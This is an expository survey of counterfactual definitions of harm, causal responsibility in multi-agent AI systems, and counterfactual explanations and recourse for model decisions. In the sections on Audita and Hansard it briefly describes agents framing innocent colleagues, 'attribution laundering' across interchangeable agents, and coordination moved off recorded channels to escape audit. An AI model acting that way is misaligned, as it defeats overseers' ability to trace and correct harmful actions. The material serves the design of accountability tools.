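Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare what happened with what would have happened if the agent had taken a default action, ā. Let a be the agent's actual action, x the circumstances, y the outcome, and U a number for how well the affected person fares. The harm is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) · max(0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)), summed over every outcome y*

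Here Y_ā is the outcome under do(A = ā). The max leaves out alternatives that would have been worse for the person, which count separately as benefits.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom then die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% survive. In their causal model, three independent facts determine what happens to a patient: whether they would recover untreated (probability 0.5), whether they resist treatment 1 (0.4) and whether they are allergic to treatment 2 (0.2).

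The default is no treatment, and U is 1 for survival and 0 for death. Anyone who dies after treatment 1 would also have died untreated, so the expected harm of treatment 1 is 0. Treatment 2 kills some patients who would have recovered untreated, and its expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Survival rates alone could not reveal this difference, because they show only that each treatment's harm is at most 0.2.

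To make an agent avoid harm, Richens and colleagues have it maximise U − λh, where U is utility, h is harm and λ sets how much harm matters. In a model of dosing for the drug aripiprazole, a dose slightly below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and the benefit by only 2%.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default utility d instead, a level of well-being that serves as the standard. An act harms someone if two conditions hold:

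- **H1.** The person's actual utility is below d.
- **H2.** The act, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

"Caused" has its modified Halpern–Pearl meaning, so H2 allows us to hold some actual facts fixed. For *strict* harm, it must also be true that simply switching to the alternative would not have left the person even worse off. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, measure the amount of harm as

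max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o))

where o is the actual outcome and o′ the better one. If several alternatives qualify, the largest value counts.

With a cure as the default, they get different numbers for the same treatments. Treatment 2 harms all 20% of patients it kills, including those the disease would have killed, because it pre-empts the disease. Treatment 1 harms the patients who die after it but would have survived with treatment 2, which is 0.2 × 0.8 = 16%. The last column's figure for no treatment, 0.5 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.2) = 46%, follows from the same method but is not in their paper.

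| Choice | Survive | Harmed, compared with no treatment | Harmed, with a cure as the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | 0% | 46% |
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 10% | 20% |

Beckers and colleagues object to the zero in the first row because it would make treating nobody preferable to treatment 2. That follows if one only minimises harm, but an agent that maximises U − λh would prefer no treatment to treatment 2 only if λ were above 3. Richens and colleagues also allow other defaults. If guidelines require treatment 1 and a doctor does nothing, the default can be treatment 1, which makes the harm of doing nothing 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Richens and colleagues object to the 16%, because doctors would normally call treatment 1 less effective for those patients, not harmful.

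### When something else would have done the same damage

The two definitions can also disagree about whether there was any harm. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a military drone bombs a refugee camp by mistake. If it had not, rebels would have attacked the camp and killed everyone there. The basic formula of Richens and colleagues gives no harm when bombing is compared with not bombing. Under H2, we can hold fixed the fact that the rebels killed nobody. The refugees would then have lived without the bomb, so the drone harmed them.

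In an appendix, *Counterfactual harm* responds with the case of a soldier drowning in a river. One enemy sniper will shoot him if his officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier dies. The officer could not have saved him, so the basic formula again gives no harm. But if we hold fixed that the first sniper did not shoot, a rescue would have succeeded. By H1 and H2, the officer therefore harmed the soldier, which seems wrong.

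The two cases have the same causal structure. Let X = 1 if the drone bombs or the officer stays put, and K = 1 if the rebels attack or the first sniper shoots. Then K := not X, and the victims die if X or K is 1. A definition that uses only the equations and one default utility must treat the drone and the officer alike. With a lower default, the officer would no longer count as harming the victims, but neither would the sniper who fired.

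Richens and colleagues can separate the cases with a version of their formula that counts only some causal paths. For the drone, this means counting the bomb's direct effect and ignoring that it forestalled the rebels. Beckers and colleagues object that modellers can then choose the paths to get the verdict they want. Richens and colleagues think the choice is unavoidable, because "did this act harm him?" can refer to the act's direct effect or its overall effect.

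Whether an action counts as strict harm can also depend on which alternatives the model includes. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds. Its driver, Bob, is supposed to have 10 seconds to take over, so the car steers into a safety fence instead and injures him. This is harm but not strict harm, since doing nothing would have injured him more. Bob says he could have avoided both collisions if the car had alerted him. If the model includes an alert as an option and Bob is right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him.

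Both definitions rely on interventions. Richens and colleagues follow Pearl's three steps, setting the action to the default. Beckers and colleagues replace the action and may also hold other variables at their actual values.

Suppose that doctors treat everyone who has the disease and nobody else, and that people without it survive. Under backtracking, if a treated patient had gone untreated, they would not have had the disease and would have lived. Every death after either treatment then counts as harm, so both treatments harm 20% of patients and the difference between them disappears.

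### Replaying a run with one message changed

Software agents make some of these counterfactuals easier to test because investigators can run the agents again. In a replay, investigators start from the record of a run, remove or alter one message, and rerun the later steps. This is an intervention in which the record supplies the background, the alteration replaces the equation for that message, and the rerun shows the consequences. Everything before the message stays the same, including the instructions and weights of the agent that wrote it.

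Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, describe a system built on this idea. Each agent signs its messages, cites the messages it acted on and states the effect it intends. The system stores this information in a record that reveals tampering. After an incident, it first discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome, such as an order to a locked machine. It then searches for causes under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition and assigns each cause the degree of responsibility that goes with that definition. Finally, it replays the run without each proposed cause and reports only those whose removal lowers the risk of the outcome.

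Audita reports causation separately from duty and breach. This matters because an agent can deliberately make an innocent colleague a cause of harm. For example, it might send a harmful command if the colleague has sent a message and behave properly otherwise, so that removing the message would prevent the harm. In 600 simulated incidents, attacks of this general kind always made the colleague a cause, but Audita never found the colleague culpable, because culpability also requires a breach of the colleague's own duties.

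Du and Chen tested the system on teams of language models solving school mathematics problems, with deliberately introduced faults. Each team had a planner, three solvers, an aggregator and a verifier. The table gives the total difference between the reported and the true degrees of responsibility.

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| A language model reads the log and names a culprit | 0.589 |
| Remove one step at a time | 0.408 |
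| Audita, causes only | 0.408 |
| Shapley values (each agent's average contribution) | 0.223 |
| Audita, with duties but no answer key | 0.159 |

A solver and the aggregator were jointly responsible for 138 of the 145 failures, so naming only one culprit would be wrong. Audita made no errors on simulated robot accidents modelled on public records. When nobody was at fault, language-model judges named someone every time, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer.

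These scores favour Audita because the "true" degrees come from the same theory of causation and duty that the system uses. They are evidence that Audita computes those degrees accurately, but not that a court would agree with them. Changing the duties while keeping the causal facts fixed also reversed findings of culpability in about 70% of cases.

Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, concentrate on agents that expect an investigation. Such agents could spread a harmful act over so many interchangeable colleagues that removing any one changes nothing, which the researchers call attribution laundering. Their design records model calls, tool calls, messages, memory writes and delegations from outside the agents' control. The effect of an agent or event X is

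v(X) = P(harm) − P(harm | do(X ← ⊥))

where ⊥ means that X is absent. Investigators can let the other agents react, or pin some of them to what they actually did. If a backup agent would have stepped in, v(X) is 0 when it is free to react but 1 when it is pinned to its actual inactivity.

Pinning does not help when two agents both send the same sufficient command. For these cases, Sardianos and colleagues compare the effect of removing all the agents with the sum of their separate effects:

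ρ = (v(all agents) − Σ v(each agent)) / v(all agents)

With two redundant commands, ρ = (1 − 0)/1 = 1. In a chain of three agents who could each have prevented the harm, ρ = (1 − 3)/1 = −2. A value near 1 therefore shows that the combination caused the harm. But ordinary backup systems also produce high values, so a high ρ is not evidence of bad intent. Hansard is only a design, and Sardianos and colleagues report no measurements of how well it works.

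### Where replay fails

A replay reproduces the original background only if the model's weights, random seeds and tool responses are available. Du and Chen also had to run replays one at a time, because processing requests together changes the order of the arithmetic, which can change the output. A company that uses a model over the internet usually controls none of these conditions, and the provider may update the model without notice. Sardianos and colleagues recommend making no causal claim in such cases if the effect of the change cannot be estimated.

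Without the original seeds, each replay draws new chance events, like the new gust of wind in the vase example, so it no longer tests what would have happened on this occasion. Even a perfect record of the original run can lack a response that the replay needs, because an altered agent may send a tool a request that no agent made in that run.

Replay also misses influence that bypasses the record. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination off the recorded channel, Audita failed to detect 0.157 of the responsibility, although it did not assign it to another agent. On 184 existing logs that nobody could rerun, a reduced version of Audita identified the responsible agent 40.8% of the time, compared with 41.3% to 51.1% for language-model judges. Audita's advantage therefore depended on investigators being able to rerun the system.

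### Responsibility for a risk

Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, divide responsibility by changing whole strategies instead of single messages. For a group J, let v(J) be the probability of the bad outcome if J's members keep their strategies while everyone else does their best to prevent it. Agent i's degree of responsibility is its Shapley value:

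Dᵢ = Σ [|J|! (n − |J| − 1)! / n!] · (v(J with i) − v(J)), summed over all groups J without i

Here n is the number of agents. The formula averages how much agent i adds to the risk across all the orders in which the agents could join the group.

In their example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and crash because neither brakes. If car 1 had braked, it would have failed to stop with probability 0.2, and if car 2 had braked, it would have failed with probability 0.6. The group values are therefore v(both) = 1, v(car 1) = 0.6, v(car 2) = 0.2 and v(nobody) = 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12.

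- Car 1: ½(0.6 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.64
- Car 2: ½(0.2 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.6) = 0.24

Car 1 is more responsible because its brakes were more likely to work. The degrees add up to 0.88, and the remaining 0.12 is risk that no strategy could remove. Mu and Najib prove that computers can calculate these degrees, and find strategies that balance them against reward, using a reasonable amount of memory. They do not test the method on real agents.

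This calculation is also an intervention, since it changes the cars' strategies but not the road. But it skips abduction, so it measures responsibility for a risk, whereas a replay concerns one run. If investigators later learned that car 2 had been on dry tarmac, where its brakes would almost certainly have worked, 0.24 would understate its responsibility for this crash.

### One hundred copies of one model

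The example here is new, and its numbers follow from the published definitions. A hundred copies of one model share a resource, such as a database, that fails if 60 or more draw on it at once. All the copies have the same weights and receive the same input, so they all draw and the resource fails. Let W = 1 if the weights make a copy draw in this situation:

Dᵢ := W, for each copy i
F := 1 if at least 60 of the Dᵢ are 1, and 0 otherwise

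If we intervene on one copy, 99 still draw and the resource still fails. The outcome depends on that copy only if 40 others hold back, so that exactly 60 draw, including that copy. So k = 40, and each copy's degree of responsibility is 1/(40 + 1) = 1/41. These degrees add up to about 2.4, so they are not shares. Mu and Najib's formula gives each copy 1/100 instead. In Hansard's terms, each copy has an effect of 0, all of them together have an effect of 1, and ρ is 1.

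Backtracking keeps the equation Dᵢ := W. If one copy had not drawn, the weights would have been different, no copy would have drawn, and the resource would have survived. Each copy therefore counts as a but-for cause with degree 1. A copy in a test environment that never touched the real resource also counts as one, because its behaviour is equally good evidence about the weights. This is the same mistake as counting the clerk's note as a cause of the prisoner's death.

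Intervening on the weights also changes all the copies at once, and it identifies the weights as the cause without blaming the test copy.

| What changes | Does the resource survive? | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| One copy, by intervention | No | 1/41 for each copy |
| One copy, by backtracking to the weights | Yes | 1 for each copy, including the test copy |
| The weights, by intervention | Yes | 1 for the weights |
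| The number of copies, reduced to 59 by intervention | Yes | 1 for the decision to run so many |

For the copies, 1/41 is a poor guide to action. A copy that considers only its own draw will conclude that holding back achieves nothing, and every other copy will conclude the same. Switching off one copy afterwards wouldn't help either. An effective remedy has to either change what the copies share, for example by training the model to check the load first, or limit how many can draw.

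The developer's choice of weights is a cause with degree 1 if other weights would have made the copies hold back. Whether the choice was also harmful depends on the default. If the default is releasing the previous version of the model, and that version would also have drawn, the new release did no harm by Richens and colleagues' formula. Replaying the run could settle what different weights would have done only if there were a specific alternative model to test, and that model might behave differently from the first message on.

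The deployer's decision to run 100 copies also has degree 1, because running 59 would have been safe. With several deployers, the degree of each one's decision depends on how they divide the copies. If 100 customers run one copy each, each customer's decision has degree 1/41. If one company runs 70 copies and another runs 30, stopping the larger company's copies would save the resource, but stopping the smaller company's would not. The smaller company's decision is not a cause in a model with one variable per company, although each of its 30 copies still has degree 1/41 in a model with one variable per copy.

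Two parties with degree 1 may still deserve different amounts of blame. A deployer who knew about the limit and started 100 copies anyway could foresee the failure. A developer who sold the model to 100 customers may not have known about the limit or how many customers shared the resource. Sardianos and colleagues would pass accountability from the agents to the people and companies behind them according to what each could foresee and control, but replaying the copies' messages cannot measure foresight or control.

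## Explaining a model's decision

A bank that has refused a loan can run its model on as many imaginary applicants as it likes. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell turned this into a method of explanation in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). Their method looks for the input closest to the real one that would have led to a different decision:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y*

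Here x is the applicant's data, x′ is an alternative, d measures the distance between them, f is the model and y* is the decision the applicant wanted. The result is called a counterfactual explanation, and finding it requires no causal knowledge about applicants.

This method keeps the actual values of any features that the explanation doesn't mention, so, as von Kügelgen and colleagues point out, it neither intervenes nor backtracks. An intervention on income would let savings respond to it, while backtracking would trace the higher income back to its causes. In *Causal Explanations and XAI* (2022), Sander Beckers objects that the method departs from the interventionist reading by ignoring the effects of the change it proposes. Divyat Mahajan, Chenhao Tan and Amit Sharma (2019) object that it ignores violations of causal laws. *A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations*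 (Fatemi, Sharifian and Yassaee, 2025) gives the example of a loan applicant who is told that they should be younger and better educated.

One could also describe the method as an intervention on every feature at once, since it sets even the unchanged features to their original values. This describes the model accurately, because the model will process any combination of numbers. The objections matter when someone reads the result as a statement about the applicant.

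### A refused loan

The following example is new, and its amounts are in thousands of dollars. An applicant has an income of 40 and savings of 10. The bank's model approves a loan if income plus twice the savings is at least 70, so this applicant, with 60, falls short. Two equations describe the applicant's finances:

Income := U_I
Savings := 0.3 × Income + U_S

The actual background is U_I = 40 and U_S = −2.

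If savings stay at 10, income has to be 50. If we intervene on income, savings change with it, and the total is 1.6 × income − 4. The total reaches 70 at an income of 46.25, with savings of about 11.9.

A backtracking counterfactual instead starts by supposing that the model had approved the loan. The equations stay the same, so U_I, U_S or both must have been different, and their changes must satisfy 1.6 × (change in U_I) + 2 × (change in U_S) = 10. The changes with the smallest sum of squares are increases of 2.4 in U_I and 3.0 in U_S, which bring income to about 42.4 and savings to about 13.8.

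| Method | Income | Savings | Change in U_I | Change in U_S | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings held fixed | 50 | 10 | +10 | −3 | What income would the model accept with the savings on file? |
| Intervention on income | 46.25 | 11.9 | +6.25 | 0 | How much more would the applicant have had to earn? |
| Backtracking from approval | 42.4 | 13.8 | +2.4 | +3.0 | What would most likely have been different if the model had approved the loan? |

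Holding savings fixed is odd because someone who earns 50 and has only 10 saved is a worse saver than this applicant, as the −3 in the first row shows. Such people exist, so the combination is unusual but possible. Mahajan and colleagues' objection is stronger when no background could produce a combination.

Wachter and colleagues' search can also change both features. With squared distances, the nearest approved input is an income of 42 and savings of 14. This is close to the backtracking answer, although the search used no information about how income affects savings.

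As in the linear example, the backtracking answer depends on the variances in the backtracking conditional. Equal variances give the answer in the table. If the variance for U_S is four times that for U_I, the answer becomes an income of 40.9 and savings of 14.6. The reverse ratio gives an income of 44.5 and savings of 12.8.

### Advice that works

Recourse is advice on how a person can get a better decision. Suppose the applicant treats each income in the table as a target. At 50, savings rise to 13 and the total is 76, so the bank approves the loan, but the applicant has earned 3.75 more than necessary. If a higher income instead reduced savings, perhaps because the better-paid job required an expensive move, 50 would not be enough. An applicant who reaches the backtracking income of 42.4 and changes nothing else will have savings of 10.7 and a total of 63.9. The bank will refuse again,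 because the backtracking answer also included better saving habits.

Advice therefore has to predict the effects of an action, which requires an intervention. Amir-Hossein Karimi, Bernhard Schölkopf and Isabel Valera make this the basis of *Algorithmic Recourse: from Counterfactual Explanations to Interventions* (2021). In Fatemi and colleagues' notation, their method solves

minimise cost(A; x) subject to f(x′) = y* and x′ = F_A(F⁻¹(x))

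A stands for the features the person acts on and their new values. F⁻¹ recovers the person's background from their data, and F_A solves the equations after the intervention. In the loan example, raising income by 6.25 would work, and so would raising savings by 5. The better option is the one that is easier for the applicant, so the method needs a measure of how hard each action is. With n features, it may have to search 2ⁿ combinations.

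Von Kügelgen and colleagues agree that recourse calls for interventions, but add that one usually can't work out interventionist counterfactuals from the observational data used to train models. The formula also keeps the applicant's background fixed, but that background may change before they apply again. For example, if U_S is low this year because of a medical bill, savings may recover without any action.

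### Understanding or contesting a decision

Someone who asks how they came to be refused isn't necessarily asking what to do next. Von Kügelgen and colleagues think backtracking is promising for such questions, and propose a definition. The features x, rather than x*, explain why the model decided y rather than y* if

x* maximises P_B(x* | y*, x, y)

x* is the most probable set of features in the alternative world, given the actual features, the actual decision and the supposition that the decision was y*. An explanation that lists every feature would be hard to use, so they suggest looking for at most k features whose altered values together have a probability above a threshold α. (A continuous quantity such as income needs a range, because any exact value has probability zero.) If we also require all the other features to keep their actual values, the definition gives a version of Wachter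 and colleagues' method.

Medical diagnosis is a natural use for this kind of reasoning. Strobl (2023), in *Counterfactual Formulation of Patient-Specific Root Causes of Disease*, describes a man with jaundice. His wife had died suddenly in a car accident, after which he became depressed, drank heavily and developed cirrhosis. His grandmother had also had depression. Strobl argues that the physician finds the root cause by comparing this man with a typical person, without imagining that somebody prevented the accident. The corresponding score for a set of background variables V is

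P(D | e) − average of P(D | e_W, E_V) over the usual values of E_V

D is the disease, e is the patient's whole background, and e_W is the part of it outside V. The score is large for the wife's death because most people have not just lost a spouse. It is small for the grandmother's depression, which hardly changes the probability of disease.

Strobl first derives this score from interventions on the background variables and then gives it a backtracking interpretation. Both are possible because background variables have no causes inside the model, so setting one to a value has the same consequences as supposing that it had that value. The example supports looking for explanations in the background variables, but it doesn't show that interventions would give the wrong diagnosis.

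Contesting a decision can call for either kind of counterfactual, or neither. If the bank's file lists savings of 10 and the applicant really has 15, the applicant needs to know what the model would do with the correct figure. Correcting the file doesn't change anyone's income or spending, so running the model with only that number changed gives the right answer. But an applicant might accept the figures and argue that they are unrepresentative because a one-off medical bill reduced savings by 5. This applicant is describing how the past would have had to differ for the bank to approve the loan, which fits the backtracking reading.

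### Learning the equations

A bank with two features can write down its equations, but nobody can write down the equations that produce a photograph. Kladny, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations*, train neural networks to represent them. The researchers supply the causal graph, and each network learns one equation from data. The equations must be invertible, so that the observed values identify the background exactly. The method then finds the closest background that makes the antecedent true:

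minimise Σ wᵢ · ‖uᵢ* − uᵢ‖² subject to the antecedent

A larger weight wᵢ means the method tends to change the corresponding background variable less. A second version draws random samples to show the user a range of alternatives.

This finds the most probable background, whereas von Kügelgen and colleagues' definition requires the most probable features. Both give the same result in the loan example because its equations are linear. The results can differ when the equations are nonlinear, because nonlinear equations can map equally wide ranges of background values to feature ranges of different widths.

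Kladny and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits whose strokes vary in thickness (T) and brightness (I):

T := 0.5 + U_T
I := 191 · σ(0.5·U_I + 2T − 5) + 64

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Thicker strokes are brighter. To show what a digit would have looked like if it had been brighter, intervention left its thickness unchanged and produced thin, bright digits unlike those in the data. Backtracking made the strokes thicker as well. When the digit was made thicker instead, both methods gave the same answer, because thickness has no cause in this model except its own background variable.

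That agreement depends on having the right graph. When the researchers reversed the arrow between thickness and brightness, the backtracking answer to the thickness question began to vary with the choice of distance.

They also used photographs of celebrities, with age, gender, beard and baldness as attributes. One question was how a picture of an elderly woman would have looked if she had had a beard. Backtracking changed the gender attribute and then increased baldness, because the learned equations make baldness more common in older men. A method without a causal model also changed gender but left baldness unchanged.

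The table gives averages over 500 questions about such attributes. Lower numbers are better in every column, and the first two columns use squared distances.

| Method | Change in attributes | Change in background | Implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest attributes, no causal model | 1.778 | 2.304 | 0.984 |
| Nearest image, no causal model | 0.852 | 1.286 | 0.153 |
| Intervention | 0.513 | 0.674 | 0.374 |
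| Backtracking with a wrong graph | 0.690 | 0.504 | 0.311 |
| Backtracking | 0.611 | 0.498 | 0.301 |

A different method does best in each of the three columns. Backtracking changes the background least, but it is designed to minimise this change, and the researchers measured it with the same learned equations. It also beats the wrong graph by only 0.006, far less than the variation between questions. With absolute instead of squared distances, the wrong graph does clearly worse than backtracking (0.400 against 0.310), but intervention nearly ties with backtracking, at 0.314. Kladny and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth for counterfactuals and no universal measure of their quality.

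Their method also differs from Wachter and colleagues' in explaining real attributes rather than a model's predictions. A prediction is a fixed function of the model's input, so it can change only if the input does, whereas a real attribute can also change through causes that affect it alone. When Kladny and colleagues asked about a bearded man without his beard, backtracking changed little except the beard, as if he had shaved. A method that explained only a prediction of "beard" from the other attributes had to change his gender. This advantage disappears for a refused loan, where the prediction is the decision being explained, but it matters if the question is why the applicant later failed to repay.

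### Between nearby inputs and nearby backgrounds

The closest background can lead to features that look quite different from the actual ones. Fatemi and colleagues therefore penalise both kinds of distance:

minimise d_X(x, x′) + λ · d_U(u, u′) subject to f(x′) = y*

When λ = 0, the formula is Wachter and colleagues' method. As λ grows, its solution approaches that of Kladny and colleagues. The formula is a special case of von Kügelgen and colleagues' definition, with a backtracking conditional that decreases as either distance grows.

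The test used the German Credit dataset with linear equations, in which gender and age affect the size of the loan, which affects how long the borrower takes to repay it. The model rated a 24-year-old woman as high-risk, and each method searched for a similar applicant whom the model would rate as low-risk. The last column shows the loan divided by the number of months, ignoring interest.

| Method | Age | Loan | Months | Monthly repayment |
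|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual application | 24 | $4,308 | 48 | $90 |
| Wachter and colleagues | 24 | $4,308 | 32.8 | $131 |
| Karimi and colleagues | 24 | $4,308 | 32.8 | $131 |
| Fatemi and colleagues, λ = 1 | 24 | $4,087 | 33.0 | $124 |
| Fatemi and colleagues, λ = 1.2 | 24 | $3,736 | 33.3 | $112 |
| Kladny and colleagues | 27.2 | $2,727 | 35.7 | $76 |

The nearest-input and interventionist answers are identical because both change only the repayment period, which affects no other feature in this model. Fatemi and colleagues argue that their answers are more practical because the monthly repayment rises by 38% or 25% instead of 46%. By that standard, Kladny and colleagues' answer is better, since it lowers the repayment by 15%. Its drawbacks as advice are that the woman would have to be three years older and borrow 37% less. Neither is a drawback in a diagnosis, where it may be useful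 to know that an older applicant would probably have asked for a smaller loan.

The results were fairly stable with noise added to the equation for the loan. In three trials with λ = 1.2, the suggested loan ranged from $3,572 to $3,839, and the period stayed between 33.2 and 33.5 months.

Fatemi and colleagues also prove two theorems. The first is that if the equations are invertible, the result of an intervention is always among the possible backtracking results. In the loan example, intervening on income gives the same result as changing U_I alone. But the proof assumes that some background can produce the result. In Kladny and colleagues' model of digits, brightness cannot exceed 255, so no background can produce the result of an intervention that sets it to 300, even though the equation is invertible.

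The second theorem compares their method with recourse, using the distance between old and new features to measure how hard an action is. For linear models and suitable distances, some λ gives an input at least as close as the one recourse finds, with the same change in the background. This is because their method can search over any background change, including the one that matches the intervention. But its advice isn't necessarily easier to carry out. In the loan example, earning 6.25 more also adds 1.9 to savings. The applicant gets that increase without extra effort, but the theorem still counts it in the distance.

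### Restricted scope on income data

In the income study by de Aguas and Jullum, the explanation changes with both the scope and the backtracking conditional. Their classifier predicts high incomes from education, type of employer, weekly hours and occupation. For each of the 200 people with an unfavourable prediction, they generated 1,000 alternative backgrounds. The closer ρ is to 1, the more these backgrounds resemble the person's actual one.

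| Background that may differ | Favourable prediction, ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education only | 0.076 | 0.058 | 0.032 |
| All four features | 0.082 | 0.066 | 0.041 |
| Everything, including age and sex | 0.089 | 0.076 | 0.051 |

The conditional affects these probabilities more than the scope does. Going from ρ = 0 to ρ = 0.9 cuts the probability in the first row by more than half, while widening the scope at ρ = 0 adds only 0.013.

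They then looked only at the alternatives with a favourable prediction, at ρ = 0:

| Background that may differ | More education | Longer hours | Different occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education only | 0.996 | 0.766 | 0.633 |
| All four features | 0.916 | 0.772 | 0.865 |
| Everything, including age and sex | 0.915 | 0.797 | 0.877 |

Hours and occupation often change even when only the background variable for education is allowed to differ, because education influences both in the fitted equations. Someone who wants an explanation in which occupation stays the same therefore has to ask for that separately.

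In the bottom row, where everything may differ, setting ρ = 0 makes the alternative person a fresh draw from the fitted population, unconnected to the actual one. The figure 0.915 then means only that people with favourable predictions usually have more education than the person in question. A higher ρ would be better for explaining an individual case, but favourable alternatives then become rare. At ρ = 0.9, with only education free to vary, 57.5% of the people had no favourable alternative among their 1,000, so any summary of the favourable alternatives leaves those people out.

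The classifier was right 78.9% of the time. Predicting an income of $50,000 or less for everyone would have been right about 75% of the time, since 24.8% of the people in the test data earned more than that. De Aguas and Jullum use the data only as an illustration and draw no conclusions about income. They show that setting the four features directly would reproduce their explanations exactly. But the explanations would count as recourse only if a person could change all four features together, and few people can choose their education, employer, hours and occupation at once.

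### Fairness without changing anyone's race

Tests for discrimination often check whether a model would have decided differently if the applicant had been of another race or gender. On the interventionist reading, this means intervening on race or gender. Critics doubt that such an intervention makes sense, so von Kügelgen and colleagues suggested backtracking as an alternative.

Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024) develop the idea in *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* by keeping legally protected characteristics fixed and varying the other initial conditions. They ask what would explain a different outcome "for you as you actually are or could be". An earlier workshop paper by the same researchers, *Backtracking Counterfactual Fairness*, defines fairness by whether changing a person's predicted outcome would place an undue burden on them, but leaves open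 what makes a burden undue.

The loan example can show how this works. Suppose a second applicant also has an income of 40 and savings of 10, but belongs to a group that faces higher rents and saves less of each extra dollar:

Savings := 0.1 × Income + 6

The bank's model treats the two applicants identically, but the first would get the loan with an income of 46.25, while the second would need 48.3. Under backtracking, the smallest background change that leads to approval has a length of 3.9 for the first applicant and 4.3 for the second, about 10% more. Comparing inputs and decisions would not reveal this difference. The calculation doesn't settle whether the extra 10% is undue, which is a moral and legal question.

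If race is kept fixed, the modeller doesn't have to say what changing it would involve. They still have to say how income and savings vary with race, and mistakes there will distort the burdens. Some applicants will also suspect that the bank refused them because of their race, and want to know what would have happened if their race had been different. A method that keeps race fixed can show them only that people like them face a heavier burden.

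### Explaining a language model's output

The same distinctions apply when a language model makes the decision. Suppose a model reads a CV and recommends rejecting the candidate. To find out why, a user looks for a nearest-input explanation by changing "five years of experience" to "eight years" and running the model again. The dates of the candidate's jobs may still add up to five years, so the model could be reacting to the contradiction instead of the experience. An intervention on experience would also update its effects, such as seniority and salary. A backtracking counterfactual would trace the eight years to a change in the candidate's past, such as leaving university earlier, and would update the graduation date to match.

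A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so we face the same choice as with the gust of wind in the vase example. Suppose the model recommends an interview with probability 0.4 for the original CV and 0.7 for the edited one. In each run, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and recommends an interview if the number is below that probability. The model rejected the original CV, so the number was at least 0.4. If we keep the same number, the edited CV gets an interview if the number was between 0.4 and 0.7, and the probability of that is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. If we draw a new number, as normally happens when a user resubmits the edited CV, the probability is 0.7.

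For teams of language-model agents, Audita and Hansard use the interventionist reading, since they change a message and leave everything before it alone.

A user can also ask a language model what would have changed its answer. The model can generate a reply without processing an altered CV, so the reply may be wrong even if it describes a plausible candidate. If the reply is that eight years of experience would have been enough, the user can test this by editing the CV and running the model several times.
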